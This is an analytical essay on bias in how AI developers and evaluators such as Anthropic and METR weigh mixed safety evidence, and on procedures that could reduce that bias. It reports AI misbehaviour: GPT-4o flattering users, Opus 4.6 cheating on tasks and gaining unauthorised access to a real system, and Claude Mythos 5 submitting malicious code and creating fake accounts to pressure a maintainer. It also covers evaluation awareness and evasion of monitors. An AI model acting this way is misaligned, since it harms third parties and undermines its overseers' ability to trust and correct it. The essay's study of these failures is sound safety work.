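Anthropic's public position changed within days. In the same week as METR's assessment, the company stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced in an amended filing that it had met it. The company based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. The rule has allowed either basis since July, but nothing Anthropic has published settles why the company did not expect in August to pass 2, when its estimate was already just under 2. The answer may depend on how far ahead "expect" is meant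 to apply.

### Bias, clarification or a vague threshold?

The case for bias is that Anthropic followed up the alarming survey answers but not the reassuring ones, then forecast that the next set of alarming answers would shrink. Its public summary was also more reassuring than the material behind it in three places. It counted a missing answer as a no, dropped the word "modest", and wrote "not yet" about an estimate just under 2. If such slips were equally likely to go either way, all three would be reassuring one time in eight.

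That evidence is suggestive but weak. METR was checking whether a reassuring argument held up, so it had more reason to notice wording that overstated safety than wording that understated it. Its list of faults may itself come from one-sided checking.

If the review leaned towards reassurance, it is also unclear whether that would be the bias Lord, Ross and Lepper described. Their subjects defended what they already believed. In February Anthropic expected its models to cross the threshold soon, so a reviewer who shared the company's published view and read the evidence to fit it might have been too quick to see danger. A lean towards reassurance fits better with an assigned role, like that of the auditors who judged a company's accounts more leniently when they imagined working for it. People trying to rule something out may read an ambiguous answer as a reason to do so. But no one has published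 what the individual reviewers believed, and a person can expect models to cross a threshold soon while being sure that the current one is below it.

The follow-up was partly reasonable clarification. Someone who thinks a model can replace a researcher, but also thinks the model can't finish a week-long task with help, has probably misunderstood one of the questions. A colleague who believed the threshold had been met would accept that as a reason to ask again, which is one sign of doubt rather than bias. But this reason applies to only "several" of the five people, and it doesn't explain why Anthropic reported a person who never answered as a no.

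The threshold was also badly specified, and this explains more of the record than either of the other readings. If Anthropic is right about the follow-up, up to five of its 16 technical staff answered a different question from the one it meant to ask. Nobody checked the other eleven, some of whom may have done the same. The company had no cut-off for the survey and no agreed way to turn a count of opinions into a level of risk. The July threshold replaced the job description with a number, but reasonable choices of method put that number anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9.

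A vague threshold leaves room for bias, because a reviewer who leans either way can defend her answer. On the public evidence, the most likely account of the February survey is that the question was unclear and the checking that followed was one-sided. This could have happened without anyone pushing for a particular result. Summaries of five conversations aren't enough to settle whether a preference for reassurance also played a part.

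Anthropic's confidence moved against the prediction that people become surer of their view after seeing mixed evidence.

| 2026 | Anthropic's conclusion | Its stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| February | Opus 4.6 below the threshold | lower than for any previous model |
| April | Mythos Preview below the threshold | lower again |
| August | research faster, but not yet twice as fast | in private, plausible that it was more than twice |
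| November | threshold met | based on expected progress |

The company moved towards the unwelcome conclusion at each of the four steps. That pattern might mean it was reacting too little each time, but only if the question had stayed the same. The company was judging newer models each time, and by the end it was using a different threshold. It had also forecast in February that the margin would disappear.

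Anthropic also published much of the evidence its critics used. Its own system card reported the 11, 3 and 2 split and the scores that exceeded the marks it had set. It had the power to veto METR's first review but allowed it to be published without redactions. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but still prepared the sabotage risk report that crossing the threshold would have required. It therefore had less to gain from a reassuring verdict, at least under its own policy.

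However, a reviewer can disclose a problem openly and still give it no weight. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complains in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report in effect concedes several of his objections and then reaches the conclusions it would have reached anyway.

Some people outside Anthropic changed their minds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But METR's team arrived at a speed-up of about 2 times. Cotra called the result the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz changed his view only a little, as one would expect from someone who had already predicted the finding.

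Their earlier mistake was understandable, because someone who looked only at released models could see one large jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise a steady trend. The faster pace shows up when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) describes one of these, a stronger model that the company did not plan to release.

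METR's team, then, abandoned a forecast after seeing mixed evidence, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of biased assimilation. But the finding was unwelcome only in the narrow sense that it contradicted their numbers. METR exists to look for dangerous abilities in AI, so fast acceleration may still fit its staff's general outlook. A harder test would be whether a group that expected danger changes its mind after reassuring results.

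## Which way have other safety decisions leaned when the evidence was mixed?

In some documented cases, developers acted on the more alarming reading of unclear evidence, which they would not have done if lab teams simply discounted signs of risk. But the published cases are not a random sample, so they can't show how often labs lean towards release or caution. Companies tend to explain a bad release once the public has noticed it, and to announce caution when it makes them look good. A team that talks itself out of a worry and turns out to be right, or lucky, has little reason to publish anything.

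### A launch despite testers' unease

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch.

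Automated evaluations of OpenAI's update generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. But some of the experts who try out each model by hand felt that its behaviour was slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of this, but launched it because users had responded well, and later described that decision as "the wrong call". Simon Willison, a programmer, thought the biggest mistake was putting the metrics ahead of the testers' judgement (Willison, 2025).

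The favourable evidence was weaker than it looked. OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy, and good scores on other tests revealed little about it. The A/B tests relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI had also added such ratings to the update's training, so the model had been trained partly to win the approval that the A/B tests measured.

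Suppose 10% of updates are too sycophantic, and users like 90% of those and 70% of the rest. A good A/B result then raises the probability that an update is too sycophantic from 10% to 12.5%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of the others, their unease then raises it from 12.5% to 30%. These numbers are invented, but when users enjoy a fault, their approval is not evidence that the fault is absent.

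OpenAI's staff may have believed the metrics because they wanted to launch, or they may trust metrics over testers' impressions even when the metrics are unfavorable. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing what OpenAI does when testers love an update but users dislike it, and its account describes no such case. The account also benefits from hindsight, since companies don't publicly explain launches where testers' unease proved unfounded.

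### Caution when nobody could rule out the danger

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, because it could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. It had not concluded that the model could do this. According to Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, one factor in the decision was that Anthropic's own trials had found notable uplift, meaning that novices did better with the model than without it.

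OpenAI took a similar approach in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High capability in biology without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. It did the same with GPT-5 in August.

A team that wanted to dismiss alarming results could have cited the size of earlier uplift trials, which Zhang and colleagues describe as extremely small, with around 8 to 10 participants. Both companies strengthened their safeguards anyway. OpenAI also leaned towards release in April and towards caution in July, so a constant preference for reassurance can't explain both decisions.

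The default in each case explains the decisions better. In biology, both companies let doubt about a threshold count against the model. OpenAI had no equivalent rule for a model's personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, and OpenAI used evaluations of faults such as deception mainly to track progress. The testers therefore had to make a case against launching that rested on more than a vague feeling.

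For the same reason, the biology decisions reveal little about how anyone read the evidence. A reviewer who puts the chance of danger at 10% and one who puts it at 60% can both truthfully report that they can't rule it out. Caution was also affordable, because both companies could still release their models. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a reply to a critic in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, counts the biological safeguards among the steps that were "very costly to us commercially". Mowshowitz, who often criticises the company, agrees that the steps Amodei lists had a substantial cost. But filtering questions about biology costs a company less than shelving a model, so a decision to shelve one would be stronger evidence that the company's staff take unwelcome results seriously.

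Safeguards can also fail after a company has decided to use them. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the company's report, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that screen for dangerous requests. The company retrospectively raised its rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

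### Two trials with novices

In February 2026, two teams published trials testing whether AI helps novices with biology that someone could misuse. One found almost no difference on its main measure, and the other found a large one. These trials resemble the 1979 materials more closely than anything else in AI safety.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model the production of a virus. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without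 the usual safety classifiers. Staff who graded the work did not know which group it came from.

Zhang and colleagues, mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, gave novices problems to solve on a computer. Ten people without scientific backgrounds answered mostly multiple-choice questions, sometimes with AI and sometimes without it. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, were split into one group that did longer tasks with AI and another that did them without it.

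| | Laboratory trial | Computer trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 57 |
| Time | 39 sessions of four hours | up to 13 hours on the longest tasks |
| Main measure | completed three core tasks | accuracy on eight sets of problems |
| Internet only | 6.6% | about 5% |
| With AI | 5.2% | about 17% |

The laboratory result is less reassuring than its headline suggests. Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. If AI made no difference, a split like this would happen about 25% of the time. If AI doubled people's chances, it would happen about 10% of the time. A reviewer who thought these two possibilities equally likely beforehand should therefore give the doubling about a 29% chance afterwards. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 19% without AI and 40% with it, and they acknowledge that the trial was too small for the low rates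 they observed.

On most of the other measures, people with AI did better. In the cell-culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, more people completed the step with AI than without it. In an analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a doubling. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered in advance.

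The computer result is less alarming than its headline figure. Zhang and colleagues write in the abstract that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy rose by a factor of about 3.4. AI gave no advantage on the long virology task, where the average score was 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without. The researchers suggest this was because they had given everyone the key scientific paper. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for this task.

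Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with AI had little difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. But that figure counts everyone who didn't mention difficulty, which is weaker evidence than asking them directly. This is a small example of an alarming conclusion going slightly further than the data.

The teams drew different lessons for policy. Hong and colleagues warned that strong scores on knowledge tests may overestimate how much a model helps in a laboratory. Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers must either show that their models don't make dangerous biology meaningfully easier or strengthen their safeguards substantially. Amodei's reply was closer to Zhang and colleagues' position, since he justified Anthropic's safeguards by citing "concerning results in bio uplift trials". Someone who thinks companies exaggerate the danger could cite the 5.2%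 and 6.6% figures instead.

A reviewer's preference between these trials would not reveal bias in the way the 1979 ratings did. Lord, Ross and Lepper paired each method with each result, but here only the laboratory trial had the reassuring result. A reviewer might trust that trial more because making a weapon requires practical skill, and might have said so before seeing any results.

It is easier to check whether she applies her objections to both trials. She might dismiss the laboratory trial because its models dated from mid-2025, but so did most of the models in the computer trial. She might object that participants used AI poorly, but this applies to both trials. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyse, and in the computer trial the models often scored higher alone than with a novice. Participants in both trials also knew whether they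 had AI, which could have affected their effort.

Either team's backers could raise suspicions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, helped pay for the reassuring laboratory trial, and a group that works to prevent biological disasters helped run the alarming one. But the laboratory team registered its main measure in advance, its funders had no authority over the design, and one of its senior authors works at METR.

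The two results are also compatible. AI could help a novice answer questions about virology without teaching them to keep cells alive. Hong's participants, with or without AI, rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what a technique looks like. Someone who accepts both results should worry more about planning than about laboratory work, at least for 2025 models.

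### METR's reviews of the evidence on misalignment

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave well for that reason, but it may also behave badly because it has concluded that nothing in the test is real. A reviewer could therefore lean in either direction by citing evaluation awareness to discount only the results she dislikes.

In its February 2026 sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argued that the risk of the model's own actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with this conclusion but finds parts of the argument weak. METR was "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected that models could recognise the test scenarios as artificial, and wanted Anthropic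 to find out how often models did so and how it changed their behaviour.

METR also listed examples of clear misbehaviour, including deception in Vending-Bench, a test in which the model runs a simulated business. METR found this less worrying because the model sometimes indicated that it thought it was in a game. It had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated on its tasks, compared with five for the previous model, but cautioned that it had not checked the two models in the same way.

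METR responded especially even-handedly to one piece of private information. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at carrying out suspicious side tasks unnoticed when told to. Anthropic then told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's true performance was probably lower. METR became slightly less worried about that ability, but it also became slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered problems in Anthropic's other experiments, which a reviewer who only wanted reassurance would not have done.

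Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's criticisms, and METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones from the second version of its review. This process could make a case look better than it is, because a developer has more reason to supply information that settles an objection than information that raises a new one. But Anthropic also gave METR some unflattering information, including that its scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed on 4% of the tasks.

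METR would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. It also suspected that the model might have misbehaved without anyone detecting it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) supports this suspicion. It reports that in January, before the release, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a security evaluation, and that Anthropic discovered this only in August.

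When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low" that month, it acknowledged that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". This is another case in which a developer chose the higher risk rating when the evidence was unclear, though the difference was only one step on its own scale.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the new assessment for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They described Anthropic's report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

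METR's agreement is therefore less reassuring than it seems. If the risk is low because models can't yet do much harm, it will rise as they become more capable, even if they are no more misaligned than before. Anthropic says one limitation of its analysis is that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

### Are worried researchers too easily alarmed?

Developers might be too easily reassured, but researchers who expect danger could make the opposite mistake. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make this criticism of research on scheming, the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. They take the risk seriously but think the evidence is too poor for strong claims either way.

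They compare the field with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee named Washoe made the signs for "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. Her admirers took this as the invention of a new phrase without working out how often such a pair would occur by chance. The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had hoped that his own chimpanzee would learn language, later recorded and counted its signs and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting them. He published the negative result, and funding for ape language research collapsed.

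Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in studies of scheming:

- **Anecdotes.** A well-known story has GPT-4 hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lying to get help with a test meant to block bots. In fact, a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.
- **Missing controls.** In one experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to certain questions, and it did. This can't distinguish a model that strategically hides its abilities from one that follows instructions.
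- **Unclear theory.** A model that receives conflicting orders to finish its work and to shut down may waver between them. It might waver in the same way between two desserts, and nobody would find that sinister.
- **Overstated interpretation.** Researchers who studied cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to confuse the opponent, though a model might simply have played badly.

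Summerfield and colleagues suggest that motivated reasoning contributes to these faults, because most safety researchers are sincerely worried about AI and a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers. This suggestion is the least well-supported part of their argument. They show that some alarming studies are weak, but not that the same researchers would judge an equally weak study more harshly if it found models to be safe. Without that comparison, haste, inexperience or the difficulty of the subject could also explain the faults. Summerfield and colleagues also credit the field with high standards for publishing data and code.

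A defender of the research can answer that an anecdote is sometimes enough. One clear case refutes the claim that models never deceive people without being told to, although it can't show how common such deception is. The researchers who observed a model hiding insider trading from its manager limited their claim in this way, calling their single example an "existence proof". Summerfield and colleagues reply that such caveats don't stop others from citing the work as firmer evidence than it is.

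Artificial tests can be a poor guide to both bad and good behaviour. Summerfield and colleagues argue that bad behaviour in a contrived story reveals little about how a model will act elsewhere. METR made much the same argument about good behaviour in Anthropic's simulated scenarios. A reviewer who accepts only one of these arguments should be able to explain why artificial settings undermine only that kind of evidence.

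Summerfield and colleagues are sceptical about evaluation awareness too. In one study, models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of ordinary use, but Summerfield and colleagues object that sorting other conversations is different from recognising one's own situation. Opus 4.6's remarks about being in a game are closer to recognising its own situation, though it made them only occasionally.

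### When the targets were real

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security evaluations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside company's setup had connected them to the internet.

The incidents can support opposite conclusions. A model that believed its targets were imaginary may have been doing what it was asked, but if it noticed that they were real and carried on, its values are in question. In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed the faulty setup rather than misaligned goals. It later retreated from this explanation, according to a critic's list that Mowshowitz reprints. By 31 August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, which were willing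 to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task and engaged in motivated reasoning.

Anthropic also searched for more incidents. It had found the first three in about 141,000 transcripts, and it later extended the search to about 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged. The wider search found no other incidents as serious as the four already known. That is reassuring if Claude is a reliable judge of transcripts like these, many of which record its own behaviour.

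An incident at the UK AI Security Institute was harder to blame on a faulty setup, because the institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported that no harm resulted.

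This evidence meets some of Summerfield and colleagues' standards, because it includes a rate as well as a story and nobody had invented a victim. The institute where those critics work also ran the kind of comparison they had called for, and *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the results. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked no less often. Asked separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful. These results make it less likely that the model was simply confused about what was real, though it may not have believed the researchers. The results also do not establish scheming, because a model can do serious and dishonest things to finish an assigned task without having a hidden goal of its own.

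Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Readers can take this as progress or as better detection of tests, depending on whether they trust Anthropic's training. Comparing attack rates between runs where the model mentioned a test and runs where it didn't would help, but a model can recognise a test without saying so.

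## Which review procedures reduce biased weighing?

Reviewers can't set their opinions aside at will, but a company can change what they learn first, which questions they answer and who checks their work. No published experiment appears to have tested such changes on an AI company's safety team. The evidence comes from students, other professions and published reviews by developers and outsiders.

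### Imagining the opposite result

In 1984 Lord and colleagues tested a remedy for the bias they had reported five years earlier. They again showed supporters and opponents of capital punishment conflicting studies of whether it deters crime. They gave one group no advice and told a second to be as objective as possible, like a judge or juror weighing all the evidence. They told a third group to ask themselves at each step whether they would have given the same rating if the same study had had the opposite result.

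Asking people to be fair did not reduce the bias, but asking them about the opposite result did. This fits the cause that Lord and colleagues proposed. If people are biased because a possibility never occurs to them, telling them to try harder won't help, since they already think they are being fair. A second experiment tested how people judge personality, where they tend to look for signs of the trait they expect. Considering the opposite again worked better than trying to be unbiased. The two experiments had only 150 participants in total, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

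A reviewer at an AI company could put the question to herself like this:

> This trial found that volunteers with the model did no better than volunteers without it. Suppose it had used the same volunteers, tasks and graders but found that the model tripled their success. What faults would I have found in the trial, and do they also apply given the actual result?

The question should be about faults, not the reviewer's overall verdict, which may properly depend on what she already had good reason to believe.

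There is some evidence that experts benefit too. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) studied anchoring, the pull of a suggested number on people's estimates, and found that experts who listed arguments against the number were less affected by it. A safety team that begins with last quarter's rating of "very low" has an anchor of this kind. Before starting on the new report, the team could list reasons why that rating might now be wrong.

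The main weakness of asking a reviewer whether she would have accepted the opposite result is that she has to imagine her reaction, and she may sincerely but wrongly believe that she would have accepted it. Russo found that people could not tell how much they had distorted information. A colleague can check her answer only if she writes it down. The question also doesn't help with evidence she never looked for.

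### Judging the method before the result

A company can have reviewers judge a test's method before they know the result, so they don't have to imagine how they would have judged it had the result been different. In the 1979 experiment, students read each study's result before its method, which gave them a reason to like or dislike the method. In Mahoney's study, referees who saw no results rated the manuscript's method about halfway between the ratings from referees who saw welcome results and those who saw unwelcome ones.

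Reviewers can improve some choices only before the data are collected. METR's advice to Anthropic on survey wording and answer options, for example, would have been of little use after staff had answered.

Reviewers can also write down how likely each result would be if the model were dangerous and if it were not. Suppose a reviewer thinks a dangerous model would set off an alarm in a test 80% of the time, and a safe one 20% of the time. If she starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous, an alarm should raise her estimate to 31%, and no alarm should lower it to just under 3%.

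The reviewer may be tempted to play down a possible alarm by saying that safe models would set it off 60% of the time. An alarm would then raise her estimate to only 13%, but no alarm would lower it to only about 5%. If she has to choose this rate before the test, she can't make an alarm less worrying without also making the absence of one less reassuring. Choosing it afterwards would let her use 60% if the alarm went off and 20% if it didn't, without anyone noticing.

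Blind analysis applies the same idea to data that researchers already have. Analysts work on data in which someone has hidden the labels or altered the values. They find errors, decide which data to exclude and settle on a method before they see the real result. Without blinding, people tend to look for errors only until the result seems right. In a 2015 article in *Nature*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter urged more fields to adopt this practice from physics.

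Blind analysis could have helped in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. So few novices finished the core tasks that the researchers turned to an analysis they had not planned, and readers have to wonder whether they would have chosen it if it had supported the opposite conclusion. An analyst who could see how few people had finished, but not which group they belonged to, could have made the same change without raising that doubt. Blind analysis could also have helped METR measure the pace of Anthropic's progress, since the answer depended heavily on the method.

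Some evidence suggests that blinding matters in practice. Drug Discovery and Development's *Scientists Exaggerate Results Without Blind Trials, Study Claims* (2015) reports that Australian biologists found results 27% stronger in non-blind experiments than in blind ones. But scientists who skip blinding may be less careful in other ways, which would explain some of the gap. The finding is also about researchers who could see which samples they were testing, so it applies more directly to people who grade a model's answers than to those who combine a dozen results into a rating.

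Much of the evidence about misalignment can't be blinded. A transcript in which a model attacks a real company can't be relabelled as good behaviour, and staff who use a model every day have a fair idea of how it will score. Reviewers also need to stay free to investigate surprises, but they can say which analyses they chose before seeing the results and which they chose afterwards.

### Thresholds fixed in advance

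Reviewers can read every test fairly and still decide how much danger is acceptable only after seeing how dangerous the model looks. Setting a threshold in advance is meant to prevent this. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that regulators could require "red lines" at which development must stop and "yellow lines" at which it may continue only with extreme caution. They would also have developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations so that outside experts could assess them. Development would halt if the justification was inadequate, so a company could not benefit from leaving a question open.

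A yellow line works only if models show some milder ability well before they acquire the dangerous one, and Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can robustly justify that assumption at present. The two abilities may appear together, in which case the warning would come too late. Evaluators also can't build much of a track record of forecasts if only a few generations of models separate today's models from dangerous ones.

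Reviewers who set marks in advance also need to set a rule for combining them. When three of Anthropic's four biology tests of Claude Mythos Preview reached their marks and the fourth did not, the company was left unsure. It could have decided beforehand that the trial with biologists would outweigh the automated tests, or that any two marks would be enough. Either rule might have been wrong, but nobody could have chosen it to suit the results.

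The more common objection is that developers don't keep to their thresholds. Mowshowitz wants companies to honour a threshold even when they think a particular case "should not count", because people rushing towards a release will rationalise. He would let companies change their rules, since companies that can never relax a rule will avoid making strict ones. But he thinks changing them should be much harder, especially when a decision is pending, and that companies must accept some sacrifices that seem foolish at the time.

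Anthropic's August Risk Report lists revisions to two thresholds since the previous report, one for automated AI research and one for new biological and chemical weapons. A revision is not in itself evidence of rationalising, and METR had given good reasons to think the old research threshold could miss a dangerous acceleration. A company could answer Mowshowitz's objection by applying the old threshold to any model already under review and the new one to the next model. If the new threshold is stricter, the company could apply both to the model under review. This would prevent it from avoiding an awkward result by changing the threshold, though it would sometimes have to take precautions it no longer thought necessary.

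### Safety cases and the search for doubts

Someone who writes a safety case knows the conclusion before she starts, and her job is to find support for it. This is motivated reasoning even if she is honest, and the experiments on assigned roles suggest that she will come to believe her own case. The structure of a safety case still helps other people, because it breaks a general assurance into claims they can challenge one at a time.

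*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers will inevitably have blind spots about their own systems. It recommends a systematic search for "defeaters", doubts that would undermine part of the argument if they proved correct. Some of the searchers should come from outside the company, and all of them should be explicitly assigned to find flaws, so that their role opposes that of the safety case's author.

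Barrett and colleagues also look for a more disciplined way to quantify claims. In the Delphi method, experts give separate estimates, see one another's reasoning and revise. Barrett and colleagues replace the experts with language models, so that others can repeat the process and see how it produced its figures. But if the models all err in the same direction, repeating the process will reproduce the error.

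Barrett and colleagues analyzed a seven-component fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. All seven components had to hold, so 95% confidence in the fragment required 99.3% confidence in each component. If a reviewer is 95% sure of each one, her confidence in all seven is only about 70%. A writer who rounds up a little at every step can therefore reach a reassuring conclusion without any single statement looking unreasonable. These figures assume that the components are independent, and several different arguments for the same claim could make the case stronger.

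*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a full review of a real safety case by outsiders. Google DeepMind had argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances) and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause such harm. Tests indicated that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

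Six reviewers spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They first read it separately and noted their concerns, which kept the first person to speak from setting the direction. Later they listed ways the model could cause harm, searched each part of the argument for defeaters and wrote their own counter-arguments.

The reviewers found that some of the evidence was weaker than described. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm, and described the support for this as "threat modelling and examples". They found no formal threat modelling or worked examples in the paper, only a short analogy with human employees.

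The reviewers also offered two counterexamples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after bad code sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. Both were accidents that required no stealth. The reviewers argued that if one mistaken change can get past ordinary controls, a harmful change by an AI model might too.

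How damaging this is depends on the meaning of "severe harm", which DeepMind's paper did not define. The reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. Knight Capital's loss was smaller than that, but CrowdStrike's accident caused an estimated $2 billion in losses in Britain alone. Elsewhere DeepMind has described severe harms as ones that significantly harm humanity, so it could reply that neither accident qualifies. The reviewers' most useful finding may be that "severe harm" was vague enough for both sides to be right.

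They could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case in any decision, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. Two of them also tried to calculate how strongly the test results supported the claims. Those two found this valuable because it made them look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the numbers directly useful.

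A search for defeaters is deliberately one-sided. It suits a document that argues for safety, but the same team would need to scrutinize the case for danger just as hard before anyone used its findings to estimate the risk. Otherwise the team would repeat the mistake of the reviewer who checked only the alarming studies.

### Outside reviewers

An outside reviewer may bring different beliefs to the evidence and usually has no product to sell. METR's reviews have found faults that Anthropic's own process missed, such as those in the February survey. But the terms of METR's work have varied from one review to the next.

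| METR's review, 2026 | What METR received | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Each company's most capable internal models and non-public information | Withdraw silently or redact its own information, but not veto the report |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, an interview and ten working days with the model | Review and edit the text |
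| Anthropic's misalignment assessment, October | The internal risk report | Veto or redact |
| Speed of AI research at Anthropic, November | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redact non-public information |

METR (2026) drafted the summary for Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement and approved the final text after Anthropic edited it. Readers can't tell what Anthropic changed. In the pilot, which four companies finished (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), the companies had less control over the wording but more control over whether they were included. Readers can't tell whether a fifth company left when the findings looked bad.

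METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) acknowledges that METR's dependence on good working relationships with companies affected its judgement, giving it "a relatively high bar" for objecting to redactions. In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. That standard is sensible if METR also left out flattering claims of the same quality, but the report does not say whether it did. METR stands by its conclusions.

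Redactions are harder to judge than vetoes because some have good reasons. METR has sometimes been able to compare Anthropic's published risk reports with the full versions, beginning with its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In a later review, METR (2026) considered the scope of the cuts, the reasons for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material affected the conclusions. For the November assessment, METR could list the important evidence it was and was not able to discuss. Readers could then see where they had to rely on METR's judgement, though they still could not tell whether it was right.

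In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that transparency matters because evaluators need evaluating too. If they publish only a verdict, a company can hire friendly evaluators without anyone knowing. Publishing their evidence and methods lets other scientists form their own views. She admits that redactions and limited staff make full openness impossible, and that METR did not share its prompts when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. The November assessment fell much further short of her ideal because of Anthropic's redactions.

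Outside evaluators' access is improving. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) reports that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees. The METR review that drew on the private version of the August risk report suggests what deeper access can add. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Its criteria for independence include holding no shares in the company under review.

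Closer contact brings its own danger. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers the title's question with a flat no, for several reasons:

- **Social ties.** METR itself discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks METR would probably fail the independence rules that apply to accountants.
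- **Size.** METR has about 35 employees, few of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.
- **Money.** METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. It also received $10 million from a programme at the research organisation RAND. The programme's own funder gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic.
- **Authority.** Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, which a bank can't do to a government supervisor.

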